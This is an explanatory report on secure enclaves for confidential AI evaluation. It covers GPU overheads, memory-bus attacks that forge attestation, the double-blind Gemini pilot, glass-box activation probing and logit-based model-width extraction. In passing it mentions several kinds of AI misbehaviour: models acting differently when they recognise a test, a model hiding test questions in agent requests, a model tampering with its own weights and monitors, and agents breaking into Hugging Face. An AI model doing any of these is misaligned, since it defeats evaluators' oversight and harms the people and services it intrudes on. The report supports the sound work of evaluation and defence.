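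The preparation step has a weakness that matters when testing for dangerous capabilities. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could audit the small version and deploy the original, on the grounds that one approximates the other. But the signed statement proves only that the enclave made the small version from the original, not that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the small version scored 7.5 percentage points lower on MMLU than the 16-bit version did on the GPU, partly because of different settings. A small version that has lost some of the original's knowledge could pass a biology safety test that the original would fail.

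Linking an audit to the deployed model works only if the developer serves customers from enclaves. Any change to the weights, however small, produces a new hash and calls for a new audit. Filters and system prompts also affect replies, so the enclave would have to measure them along with the model.

Amazon designs the prototype's Nitro hardware and runs the data centre, so it makes little sense to assume that the chip maker and the operator won't collude. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several makers' enclaves, so that readers can rely on whichever maker they trust. That makes the result more believable but puts the weights and questions at greater risk, because they pass through every enclave and a flaw in any of them could expose both.

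### What the protection costs on GPUs

In June 2024, NVIDIA released an enclave mode, which it calls confidential computing, for its H100 chips. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), it has since added the H200 and the newer Blackwell generation. The overhead has turned out to be much lower than Schnabl and colleagues had expected. They thought GPUs with this feature could bring it down to about fivefold.

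NVIDIA's own figure for the H100 is less than 5%. Trask, Messing and colleagues cite it for the Gemini pilot but didn't measure it themselves. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) tested one H100 with hardware support from Intel, whose processors compete with GPUs for small models. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) used the same type of Google Cloud machine as the Gemini pilot in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. They work at Anonym, a Mozilla-owned company that doesn't make chips. Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested up to eight Blackwell B200 chips in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They work at Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field.

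| Who reports it | Independent of vendors? | Chips and task | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | No | H100 | Less than 5% |
| Researchers with Intel's support | Partly | One H100, 7-billion-parameter model | 4% to 8% |
| Anonym | Yes | One H100, models with 7 and 30 billion parameters | 15% and 17% |
| Confidential.ai | No | Four or eight B200s, answering prompts with well-configured software | 1.5% to 3% |
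| Confidential.ai | No | One B200, answering prompts with standard software | 34% to 39% |
| Confidential.ai | No | Eight B200s, training | 10% to 13% |

The table gives losses as a share of the normal speed. Wang and colleagues divide by the slower speed instead, so they report their losses as 17.7% and 21.1%. In the same tests, users waited 22% and 28% longer for the first token.

Software explains much of the spread. Enclave mode barely affects the GPU's calculations, but it encrypts communication between the main processor and the GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured an extra 12 microseconds (millionths of a second) for every instruction sent to the GPU. One widely used program sent about 185 instructions for each step of text generation:

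185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

A step normally took 4.5 milliseconds, so the delay cut the speed by about a third. Bundling the instructions together avoids most of the delay. Wang and colleagues did not measure where their losses came from, so better software might have reduced those too.

The loss also depends on the type of test. On eight B200s, it was about 14% when replies were 256 tokens long and about 1% when they were 2,048. A multiple-choice biology test, with its short replies, would probably be closer to the higher figure. *EnclaveX* (2026) found on the H200, as others had on the H100, that the loss shrinks when the GPU handles more or longer prompts at once.

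None of this would prevent an evaluation. With a 17% loss of speed, a five-day test would take six days. The slowdown matters more if a developer serves all its customers from enclaves, as Attestable Audits requires. But developers may also want enclaves to protect against theft. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues' *AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports that more than 20 experts ranked confidential computing for weights, code and data as the fourth-highest priority in AI security. If developers adopted it for that reason, evaluators would need to ask for less new equipment.

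### Models that need more than one GPU

Until Blackwell, enclaves suited only fairly small models. The H100 doesn't encrypt the fast links between GPUs, so data moving between protected H100s has to take a slow route through the main processor. *Confidential LLM Inference* puts the limit for a single GPU at around 30 billion parameters, far below the size of the leading commercial models.

Blackwell chips encrypt these links. Asad and Grunseid found that a model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% of its speed on four B200s. On eight chips, a model with 397 billion parameters lost 11% with short inputs and 2% with long ones. A month earlier, *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) had pointed out that most published measurements covered models of 70 billion parameters or fewer. The new results start to fill that gap, but they come from one vendor and still need independent confirmation.

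Eight B200s together have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 gigabytes, leaving room for its working data. A model with two trillion parameters wouldn't fit at that precision, so the developer would have to compress it further or spread it over several machines. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between machines, and Trask, Messing and colleagues describe clusters of protected machines as the next milestone. As of late 2026, an enclave can hold a very large model on one machine, but nobody has published a test showing that several machines can run one at a practical speed.

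### Attacks on enclaves in 2025 and 2026

In autumn 2025, researchers disclosed three attacks that place a small device between a server's processor and its memory. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, which, according to KU Leuven, manipulates signals to reach protected memory. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap, which only observes the traffic, and then extended it to newer machines. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the extended attack.

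| Attack | Access the attacker needed | Cost of equipment | What was exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Brief physical access to the server | Under €50 | Protected memory on Intel and AMD servers with the older DDR4 type of memory |
| WireTap | Physical access to the server | Under $1,000 | An Intel signing key on a DDR4 server, which allowed forged reports |
| TEE.fail | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel signing keys and secrets in AMD enclaves on current DDR5 servers, and through them NVIDIA's attestation |

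According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the WireTap attack took under 45 minutes. Earlier researchers had estimated that equipment for such attacks cost around $170,000, so they had seemed feasible only for well-funded laboratories.

All three exploit the way server processors encrypt memory. As long as the key stays the same, identical data at the same address produce identical ciphertext. An observer can't read the ciphertext but can recognise repetitions and gradually work out what data they represent. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers varied the encryption with every write. Intel discontinued them, partly because they were slow.

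TEE.fail has the most serious consequences for AI evaluation, because an NVIDIA enclave relies on an enclave in the main processor. With a stolen Intel key, the researchers could sign a report for an enclave that didn't exist. They then presented a genuine NVIDIA report from another computer as their own and ran a chatbot application without protection, and outsiders' checks still passed. An institute deceived this way would receive correct hashes and a fresh nonce, but would send its questions to an unprotected computer.

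The chip makers replied that they had never promised protection against someone with physical access. Intel did not list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of security flaws. It advised users to find out who physically protects the machines they rely on, and pointed to a setting on newer processors that protects better against attacks like Battering RAM. It kept to this position in *TEE.fail* (2025), its announcement on the later attack. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix. Intel has also indicated that a software update can't change how existing processors encrypt memory, so a real fix would need new hardware.

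This reply is reasonable for a bank that rents computers from a large cloud company, because guards and locked cages keep strangers away from the servers. It doesn't help people who use enclaves to avoid trusting whoever holds the machine. The attacks hit some cryptocurrency networks hardest, because these let anyone join with a computer at home that produced a valid report.

Some attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the root secret from Milan, an older generation of AMD server chips. Anyone relying on those chips loses the basis for trusting the signed report. In *PAGE404* (2026), researchers shared one of NVIDIA's GH200 chips with another customer and could identify, 94% of the time, which of ten programs that customer was running. They did not identify the customer's data, and the result doesn't show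 that NVIDIA's enclave mode has the same weakness. An institute can avoid this danger by not sharing its chips. What an enclave's patterns of memory use might reveal about a language model is an open problem, according to *When Agents Handle Secrets*.

### When the developer owns the data centre

A developer that runs its own data centre has all the access TEE.fail requires, because its staff can open the servers and change the operating system. It may also have a reason to read the institute's questions. With a forged attestation report, it could read them and run a safer model than the one it sells, without the institute detecting either.

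The remedies that cryptocurrency networks are adopting don't solve this. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to show that an enclave runs in a known data centre, and *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations confirm which machines they are responsible for. These checks expose a server that an unknown operator is running somewhere else. Here, the server would be where the developer said it was, and the developer itself would confirm that it was responsible for the machine.

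Moving the test to an independent cloud company would help the institute, because the developer would no longer have access to the hardware. But it would also put the developer's weights in someone else's building, protected by the same vulnerable chips. If the institute hosted the machine itself, the developer would bear nearly all the risk. For the most valuable models, developers will probably insist on their own premises, and the institute would then need some physical assurance against tampering. Its staff could inspect a server, record the identity of its chips, seal the case and keep it under camera surveillance until the test ended. Inspecting the server only afterwards wouldn't be enough, because according to KU Leuven an attacker can carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace.

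In the Gemini pilot, Google developed the model, owned the cloud, and ran the services that signed and verified the attestation report. Outsiders could read the source code of the protected operating system but could not rebuild an identical copy, because each build uses Google's private signing keys. Trask, Messing and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, acknowledge that this requires more trust in the company. Reproducible builds and a verification service run by someone else would reduce the trust needed, but Google would still physically control the machines.

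An enclave in the developer's building still protects the questions much better than an ordinary API. It prevents the developer from keeping them by accident, for instance in a forgotten log that later becomes training data, and it stops employees without access to the hardware from reading them. To defeat it, the developer would have to tamper with its own servers deliberately, and any employee involved could report it. This protection may be enough for a routine benchmark. For questions that describe how to make a pathogen, or a test that decides whether a model may be released, the institute should also insist on inspecting the hardware or using a machine that the developer doesn't control.

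## Testing a secret model on secret questions

OpenMined has run two pilots that tested one organisation's model on another organisation's questions inside an enclave. The first, in 2024, was a rehearsal with a public model and public questions. The second, in 2026, used a secret model and secret questions.

### The rehearsal with GPT-2

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the 2024 test, which OpenMined ran with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute). Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, instead of one of its own. The institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public dataset of biology questions and answers, instead of its confidential tests.

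Each organisation set up a server for its material. As in a remote query, a researcher wrote the evaluation code using mock versions of the material. This time, however, staff on both sides had to approve the code, as well as rules on how it could use the real material and who would receive the result. The servers sent the real material over encrypted connections to an enclave that combined an AMD processor with an NVIDIA H100 GPU on Microsoft's cloud. The enclave ran the code, returned the result to the researcher and shut down.

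If the material had been secret, this would have hidden the weights from the institute and the questions from Anthropic, but little else. The outside researcher could see the model's entire architecture, which a developer of a leading commercial model would be very unlikely to accept. Anthropic could also read the code that the institute used to question the model, and an evaluator with an unusual way of testing might not accept that.

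Accounts differ on how long the evaluation took. Beers and Toner write that it ran in under two hours once the model and dataset were in the enclave. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report 28 minutes and 3 seconds for the whole process of writing and approving the computation, with everyone on one call. Moving the material, running the code and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. A company and a government body agreed on a computation and used an enclave to enforce the agreement, though neither had yet put anything in the enclave that it minded losing.

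### The double-blind procedure

Google DeepMind made the second pilot public on 27 August 2026. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) say the pilot was meant to keep test questions out of a model's training. They add that contracts and promises not to log prompts had long kept outside tests confidential, so by their account the enclave was not a response to any known leak.

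In the paper that followed in November, Trask, Messing and colleagues set out the procedure that OpenMined's PySyft software supports.

1. The developer collects the weights and the inference code, which is the program that runs the model. The evaluator collects its questions and its own code.
2. One of them rents an enclave from a cloud company and starts it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
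3. Both ask the enclave for a signed report of its software and check it.
4. Either side can upload a mock model or mock questions, so that the other can write code that will fit the real thing. A test that only sends prompts and collects replies can skip this, because the format is standard.
5. Each side uploads its real material and its code, and may black out parts of the code.
6. Each side receives the other's code, with a signed statement about what the blacked-out parts can do, and approves or rejects it.
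7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to one side or to both, as they agreed.

The weights and questions are already in the enclave at step 5, before either side has approved the other's code. Until both sides approve, the safety of the weights and questions depends on PySyft blocking any code that lacks both approvals. PySyft is open source, so both sides can read how it does this and check at step 3 that the enclave is running the version they read.

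### Approving code that one cannot read

In step 6, each side must approve a program with parts missing, relying on the agreed list of harmless functions (the allowlist). Trask, Messing and colleagues justify this by arguing that inference code may contain trade secrets, but it can be broken down into smaller and smaller functions until the pieces are too basic to be secret.

Most AI code already uses open-source libraries such as PyTorch and JAX, whose calculation functions are fairly easy to tell apart from those that access a computer network. A developer can black out the lines that show how many layers its model has and how they connect, and a tool called syft-restrict confirms that those lines call only approved functions. The evaluator can hide its scoring method in the same way.

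Trask, Messing and colleagues say that this should make each side confident of both the privacy and the truthfulness of the test, but it does more for privacy than for truthfulness. Suppose the hidden lines check whether a prompt resembles a question about pathogens and, if it does, raise the score of the token that begins a refusal. That takes only comparison and addition, which any usable allowlist would have to permit. The institute would receive a reassuring result on biology even though its questions had stayed secret. To rule out this trick, it would need evidence that the developer serves its ordinary customers with the same code, hidden lines included.

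### The runs with AVERI and Singapore

The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is now stable and generally available* (Kilpatrick and Gleicher, 2025) describes it as the fastest and cheapest of Google's 2.5 models. It ran in Google's cloud on an Intel processor and a single H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Google does not publish the model's size, but at two bytes per parameter, 80 gigabytes can hold at most 40 billion parameters.

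The evaluator in the first run was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes it as an action-oriented think tank that wants to make auditing of advanced AI possible and runs pilots, but does not aim to become a regular auditor itself. The prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety test built by MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. No model had processed them before. They were meant to elicit help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, cyberattacks and violent crime, as well as hate speech and content about self-harm.

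Gemini's replies left the enclave in encrypted form, and AVERI staff decrypted and judged them, although a diagram in the paper shows only overall scores leaving. Releasing the replies did Google little harm, since any customer can collect Gemini's replies through the API. It also let AVERI do all its judging outside the enclave. According to OpenMined, Google could not see the prompts or the replies, and the evaluators could not see the weights. If Google did not see the prompts, MLCommons can reuse them on Gemini's successors.

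Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own private prompts, meant to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore specifically. Trask, Messing and colleagues say almost nothing else about this test.

| | 2024 test | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, public | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, secret weights |
| Questions | Five rows of a public biology dataset | Unused AILuminate prompts, then Singapore's own prompts |
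| Enclave | AMD processor and H100 on Microsoft's cloud | Intel processor and H100 on Google's cloud |
| Services that checked the attestation | Microsoft's and NVIDIA's | Google's, with NVIDIA's software for the GPU |
| What the developer could see | The evaluation code | Neither prompts nor replies |
| Published results | Time taken | None |

Isaac and colleagues refer readers to the paper for the pilot's findings, but it doesn't give safety scores from either run, the number of prompts, the running time or the cost. Readers therefore learn that the procedure worked, but not whether Gemini gave dangerous help. Scores would also have had limits. MLCommons warns that a good result on its benchmark means only that the test found no critical weakness, and that experts wrote artificial prompts that would be easy to assess.

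The claim to a world first also depends on its qualifiers. Three weeks before the announcement, Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, reported that a similar system on Google's cloud could test medical AI on patient records while hiding both the records and the model's code. As far as its organisers know, the Gemini pilot was the first to test a proprietary "frontier-class" model on another organisation's closed benchmark. Even "frontier-class" is generous for a budget model more than a year old. By the time of the paper, Google had Gemini 4 Carbon, which Tom's Hardware, in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), reports is first in a widely followed ranking.

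### How far the guarantees go

In this pilot, Google could have read the prompts without breaking any encryption, although Trask, Messing and colleagues say that their method gives "cryptographic guarantees" that the developer does not receive them. Cryptography protected the memory and the connections, and secured the signatures on the report.

The largest gap was the part of Gemini's inference code that Google had not rewritten. The evaluators could neither read this code nor hold it to the allowlist. If it had copied the prompts to somewhere Google could collect them, attestation would not have revealed it, because the hash would still have matched the program the evaluators had agreed to. The pilot put real secrets into an enclave, but it did not fully test the method for approving hidden code.

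The attestation also depended on Google. Google itself signed and verified the report, and outsiders could not rebuild its protected operating system. Trask, Messing and colleagues disclose all of this and say that an enclave is not a "trustless system". A cloud company would normally have to collude with the chip maker to defeat an enclave, but Google might have been able to do so alone because this enclave ran Google code that outsiders had not read.

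Nothing suggests that Google tried to read the prompts, but even honest engineers can leave security holes in enclaves. In April 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits published *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, which reports 28 issues in an enclave system that WhatsApp had built to run AI on users' messages. Eight were severe enough that an attacker might have bypassed the privacy protection. In one case the system loaded some settings after it had calculated the hash. An insider at Meta, WhatsApp's owner, could have used those settings to make the enclave load malicious code without changing the hash that users check. WhatsApp's engineers fixed the problems that the auditors highlighted. Trask, Messing and colleagues mention that outsiders have validated how Google builds its protected operating system, but report no such audit of the pilot's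 software as a whole.

The main account of the pilot isn't independent either. The paper's 30 authors all belong to one of the five organisations that took part, and 15 list Google as an affiliation. The first author lists both Google and OpenMined. The authors' candour about the gaps counts in their favour, but "strong technical protection, if you trust Google" would describe the result better than "guarantees".

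### Can developers still cite secrecy as a reason to refuse?

In February 2025, Beers and Toner concluded that AI companies "can no longer use privacy, security, and IP as conclusive excuses" for refusing access to outside researchers. They thought the basic research problems were solved, the remaining work was engineering, and policymakers could now focus on researchers' legal position.

They relied on the study of Dailymotion's recommendations, in which the company let researchers ask a mild question about its records, and on the rehearsal with GPT-2. These cases showed that the software worked and that companies would use it. But no developer entrusted a secret model to an enclave in either case, so a developer in early 2025 could reasonably have answered that nobody had tried this with anything valuable. Evaluators also had reasons for doubt. Bucknall and colleagues argued only a month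 later, in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, that existing methods did too little to protect evaluators, and Anthropic could read the institute's code in the GPT-2 test.

Beers and Toner also had some connection to the project. They work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which OpenMined thanks for early funding and support. OpenMined names Toner among the people who guided PySyft.

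The Gemini pilot partly addresses the developer's objection. Google put the weights of a commercial model into an enclave alongside an outsider's program, with permission from its security and legal staff. In another project, EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, worked with OpenMined and used PySyft to investigate a private language model.

Google gave up little in this pilot. The weights never left its own cloud, and the evaluators received replies, which developers already sell to anyone with an account. Secrecy was never a good reason to refuse that kind of test. The enclave mainly helped the evaluator, AVERI, by letting it use prompts that it would not have wanted to send through an API. Developers cite secrecy most when researchers ask for activations, training data or usage records, and the pilot included none of these.

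Beers and Toner are therefore right about tests of a model's replies, and there is now direct evidence for small models. For deeper access, their claim is better read as shifting the burden of argument to developers. A developer that refuses should now have to explain why a protected arrangement would not work, rather than just point out that its weights are secret. Sometimes it will have a good reason. Google's engineers judged that making all of Gemini's code fit for inspection was too much work for this project, and another developer could decline to start for the same reason.

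### What takes the time

Trask, Messing and colleagues name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, ahead of computing cost. They are well placed to judge because they did the work, but they publish little that would let others check this claim.

Timings are available only for the 2024 test. Moving the material and running the code took 71 of 1,683 seconds, or about 4%, and the other 27 minutes were spent on discussion. The computing share was low mostly because the test was so small, since a GPU can run five questions through GPT-2 almost instantly. If the run had taken ten hours, the same amount of discussion would have been about 4% of the total.

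However, 27 minutes greatly understates the human effort, because it leaves out the time each organisation spent setting up its server and opening its firewall to the other. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues meant to measure the bureaucratic burden by how long each side needed to collect its internal approvals, but they give no figure. The 2026 paper doesn't record any hours. It is still plausible that computing isn't the obstacle, because enclave mode slows a GPU so little.

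The work Google left undone, rewriting inference code so that an outsider can check it, doesn't fit neatly under either heading. It is engineering, and it has to happen before any code review can succeed. A developer would have to repeat some of it whenever the code changed substantially.

Legal agreements and reviews take less work when repeated. Once a developer and an institute have signed one agreement and approved one set of code, they could run a later model through the same enclave and review only the changes. The Singapore run used the same model as AVERI's and may already have benefited, but the paper doesn't compare the two. OpenMined has also had to solve mundane problems that would otherwise come up in every project, such as two organisations updating the software at different times.

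Participants in the 2024 test complained of too much technical detail and asked for something like the padlock that a web browser shows for a secure connection. Trask, Messing and colleagues adopt this as their long-term goal. A padlock would save evaluators a lot of effort, but someone would still have to check the technical details behind it. The WhatsApp auditors found problems by examining the kind of detail that a padlock would hide. An institute without the staff to do this could rely on an independent firm that rebuilds and audits the software once for all users.

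### A trillion parameters

A trillion-parameter model fits on one machine with eight Blackwell chips only if the developer stores its weights at reduced precision. Otherwise, the test needs a cluster of protected machines, with software that schedules a long job across them, reports its progress, and calculates who pays for what.

Using more machines also leaks more information. Even when GPUs encrypt everything they send each other, the timing of their messages could reveal how the developer has divided up the model, and with it part of the architecture. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues listed this as an open problem in 2024. The reports on both pilots suggest hiding the architecture from the evaluator's own code through deferred execution, in which the evaluator describes the steps and the enclave later runs them on a model the evaluator never sees.

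Enclaves without accelerators such as GPUs have serious speed and memory problems with models above 20 billion parameters, according to slides from USENIX's 2026 conference on privacy engineering. The slides list NVIDIA's H100 and Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, as future options. If the test ran on TPUs, Google would not have to adapt its largest models to NVIDIA's hardware. But Google would then be the developer, the cloud company and the chip maker, and an enclave's protection relies on the last two being separate, so an evaluator would need some outside check on the hardware.

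### Agents that use tools and the internet

Agents pose a different problem. The procedure protects the questions by letting almost nothing leave the enclave, but an agent has to communicate with outside services to do its work. Suppose the institute wants to know whether an agent could order the materials for making a pathogen. The agent's first web search would reveal much of the task to whoever runs the search engine. If the model is Gemini, that may well be Google, which also developed Gemini.

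The safest solution is to put the tools inside the enclave, with a stored copy of web pages, imitation online shops and a sealed-off area for running programs. This should work well for coding tasks and many cybersecurity tests. It makes other tests less realistic, which is a drawback with models that behave differently when they recognise a test. The alternative is a gateway that lets the agent contact a short list of outside sites and records every request. The institute could run the gateway, but the sites' operators would still see the agent's requests, and a dishonest developer could train a model to hide pieces of the test questions in them.

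In the pilot, both sides approve all code before it runs. An agent writes new code as it goes, so the two sides would have to approve the limits of the sealed-off area instead. They would also have to decide who watches the agent. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a developer would have good reason to insist on watching, but in a double-blind test the developer can't see what its model is doing. The institute could monitor the run and stop it if necessary, or both sides could approve an automated monitor inside the enclave that raises an alarm without revealing the task.

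Trask, Messing and colleagues speculate that an enclave could halt a very capable model as soon as it tampered with its own weights or the software around it, because the hash would no longer match. The attestation they describe wouldn't do this by itself, because the enclave hashes each layer of software only as it loads. If the model changed the software later, the signed report would stay the same. To detect the change, the enclave would have to keep hashing its software throughout the run and separate the files the model may change from those it may not. Even then, the check would miss any damage the model did with tools it was allowed to use.

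## Studying a model's internals without releasing its weights

In the Gemini pilot, the evaluators worked only from the model's replies. An institute that wants to know whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test would find the activations more useful, and may want to change them as well as read them. In principle, it can do both while the weights stay in an enclave. But the results it takes away can also reveal secrets, so confidentiality also depends on what the enclave releases.

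### The glass-box proposal

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), calls this kind of arrangement glass-box evaluation. An enclave holds the model, and the evaluator studies it through an Evaluation Instrumentation Interface, a standard set of commands that return measurements from inside the model without showing the weights. Egress checks limit how much the evaluator could extract from these measurements.

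Suppose the institute wants to compare prompts that look like tests with prompts that look like ordinary use. A session could go as follows.

1. Both sides check the enclave's signed report. The developer then loads the weights, and the institute sends its encrypted prompts.
2. The institute picks a layer and asks the enclave to read the activations there. For each token, these form a list of numbers a₁, a₂, …, aₕ. The length of the list, h, is the model's hidden width.
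3. Inside the enclave, a probe turns each list into a score. The simplest kind multiplies every number by a fixed factor and adds up the results: score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₕaₕ. The institute has chosen the factors so that the score is high when the model treats a prompt as a test.
4. The institute steers the model by having the enclave replace a with a + αv while the model runs. Here v is the pattern that goes with recognising a test, and a negative α suppresses it.
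5. The egress check releases the scores and the number of replies that changed. The activations stay inside.

Anthropic has steered its own models in this way, and Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025) had already argued in March 2025 for remote studies of this kind, and described the threats to both sides and the safeguards against them. They did not know then whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters.

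The ICML proposal also describes three deployment topologies, in which the developer, the institute or an independent party hosts the machine. The host is best placed to attack the hardware, so the choice of host determines who has to trust whom. The proposal offers the three options so that more developers will agree to take part. A successful attack would do more harm here than in a test of replies, because it would expose the activations as well as the weights and the questions.

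### What exists and what is only designed

According to the proposal, the enclave technology is ready for production, but the interface is "a concrete design that requires implementation and empirical validation".

Similar tools already exist for open models. The UK's AI Security Institute built one that reads and changes activations in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. *vLLM-Lens*, a post about this tool, reports a full evaluation of the trillion-parameter model Kimi-K2.5 in under four and a half minutes on four machines. The tool covers only the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, so it would not support every study an evaluator might want to do.

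Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank where Tlaie works, has tried the tool inside an enclave. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes the trial. The authors' company, Tinfoil, supplied the enclave and sells the service, so this is a vendor's account. The trial used GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, running on eight H200 chips. Pour Demain's design lets an evaluator record activations, steer the model, calculate gradients for the input and see which experts (specialised parts of the model) process each token.

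The enclave slowed this work down by 33% to 38%, compared with 5% to 7% for ordinary use. The slowdown again comes from the delay on each instruction to the GPU. vLLM normally avoids most of this delay by recording the instructions for a token and replaying them all at once, but the measuring tool cannot run during a replay, so the GPU has to receive the instructions one by one.

| How the software ran | Time without protection | Time in an enclave | Added by the enclave |
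|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying recorded instructions | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% |
| One by one, without the measuring tool | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% |
| One by one, with the measuring tool | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% |

These times appear to come from a different model, since McCann-Sayles and Verma list GLM-5.1's figures separately, as 6.7% for the first row and 33.4% for the last. The table also shows a larger slowdown that their headline figure leaves out. Giving up the recordings makes the model about 3.5 times slower even without an enclave. The full arrangement takes almost five times as long as ordinary unprotected use (2.168 ÷ 0.445 ≈ 4.9). McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest keeping the recordings for every layer that the evaluator isn't measuring. This would recover some of the lost speed, but nobody has built it yet.

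| Part of the arrangement | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| An enclave that holds a very large model | Exists on one machine |
| Tools for reading and steering activations | Exist for open models |
| Such tools running in an enclave | One trial, on an open model |
| A standard interface for closed models | Designed |
| Egress checks | Designed; Pour Demain demonstrated its own access controls in the trial |
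| An outside study of a closed model's internals in an enclave | None published |

The software ran at a tolerable speed in the trial. The trial did not test whether the controls would protect a secret model, because anyone can download GLM-5.1 and nobody tried to steal anything. Work on hiding a closed model's architecture from the evaluator's code is also unfinished, and Trask, Messing and colleagues list it among the next milestones for their system.

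### How logits reveal a model's width

Checking what leaves the environment (the egress check) is harder than keeping the weights inside, because results that look harmless can reveal facts about the model. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed this with logits.

A language model ends by turning a list of h numbers into one logit for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary. It does this with a table of weights, W, which has l rows and h columns. If g(p) is the list that the model has computed for prompt p, then

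logits = W × g(p)

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden width. The first LLaMA models, for example, had 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192.

In a model with five tokens and a width of two, each answer consists of five logits, which are a weighted sum of the two columns of W. The first two answers are normally independent, and every later answer is then a weighted sum of those two. Someone who sees only the logits can therefore find the width by collecting answers until new ones are all combinations of earlier ones, then counting the independent answers.

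The same argument works at full size. Put the logits for n prompts side by side in a matrix Q, and the lists g(p) side by side in a matrix H. Then

Q = W × H, so rank(Q) ≤ h

The rank is the number of independent columns. It equals h if W and H both have rank h, as they nearly always do in practice once n is larger than h.

Computers round their numbers, so no answer is an exact mixture of earlier ones. Carlini and colleagues therefore calculate the matrix's singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes, and look for a sudden drop. In Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came after the 2,047th value. The method was off by at most one on five of six open models. On the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of the full width of 768, because the model uses only 757 directions.

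The researchers knew of no commercial API that returned all the logits, but several returned probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. An attacker can add a large bias to four tokens at a time to force them into the top five, then read their probabilities and subtract the bias. Repeating this for the whole vocabulary yields a complete set of logits. OpenAI gave permission to try the attack on five of its models, including the four below.

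| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The "last layer" is W, up to an unknown transformation. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for it and know of no way to continue to the previous layer, because its calculations are not simple multiplications. The width is more informative, since it usually correlates with the total number of parameters.

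The researchers warned the affected companies in December 2023. According to their blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google changed its API after the usual 90 days and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both restricted requests that combine a bias with probabilities, which makes the attack considerably more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered the bias setting, so its models were not exposed.

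An institute with white-box access would get the logits directly and would not need the logit-bias trick, but an egress rule can still prevent it from learning the model's width. If the enclave releases logits for only 50 tokens per prompt, Q has 50 rows and its rank cannot exceed 50. The rule fails if the institute can send the same prompt again and ask about 50 other tokens, so the enclave has to count the tokens released for each prompt across all requests. Carlini and colleagues considered a similar limit for public APIs and saw two problems. A limit tied to the true width would reveal the width, and attackers could spread their requests over many accounts. The second problem does not arise in an enclave with one known evaluator.

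Token probabilities can also reveal a hidden system prompt. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) use the same mathematics to compress the probabilities from several steps of a reply, then reconstruct the prompt from them. In one test, this raised the share of prompts recovered exactly from 17% to 60%.

### Recovering prompts from activations

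Anyone who has a model's raw activations can find its hidden width by counting the values in one activation vector. The activations also contain enough information to identify the prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost never produce identical activations at the last token. The proof assumes that the model's calculations are smooth and that its training started from random weights. The researchers also compared every pair among 100,000 real prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no identical activations in any model they tested.

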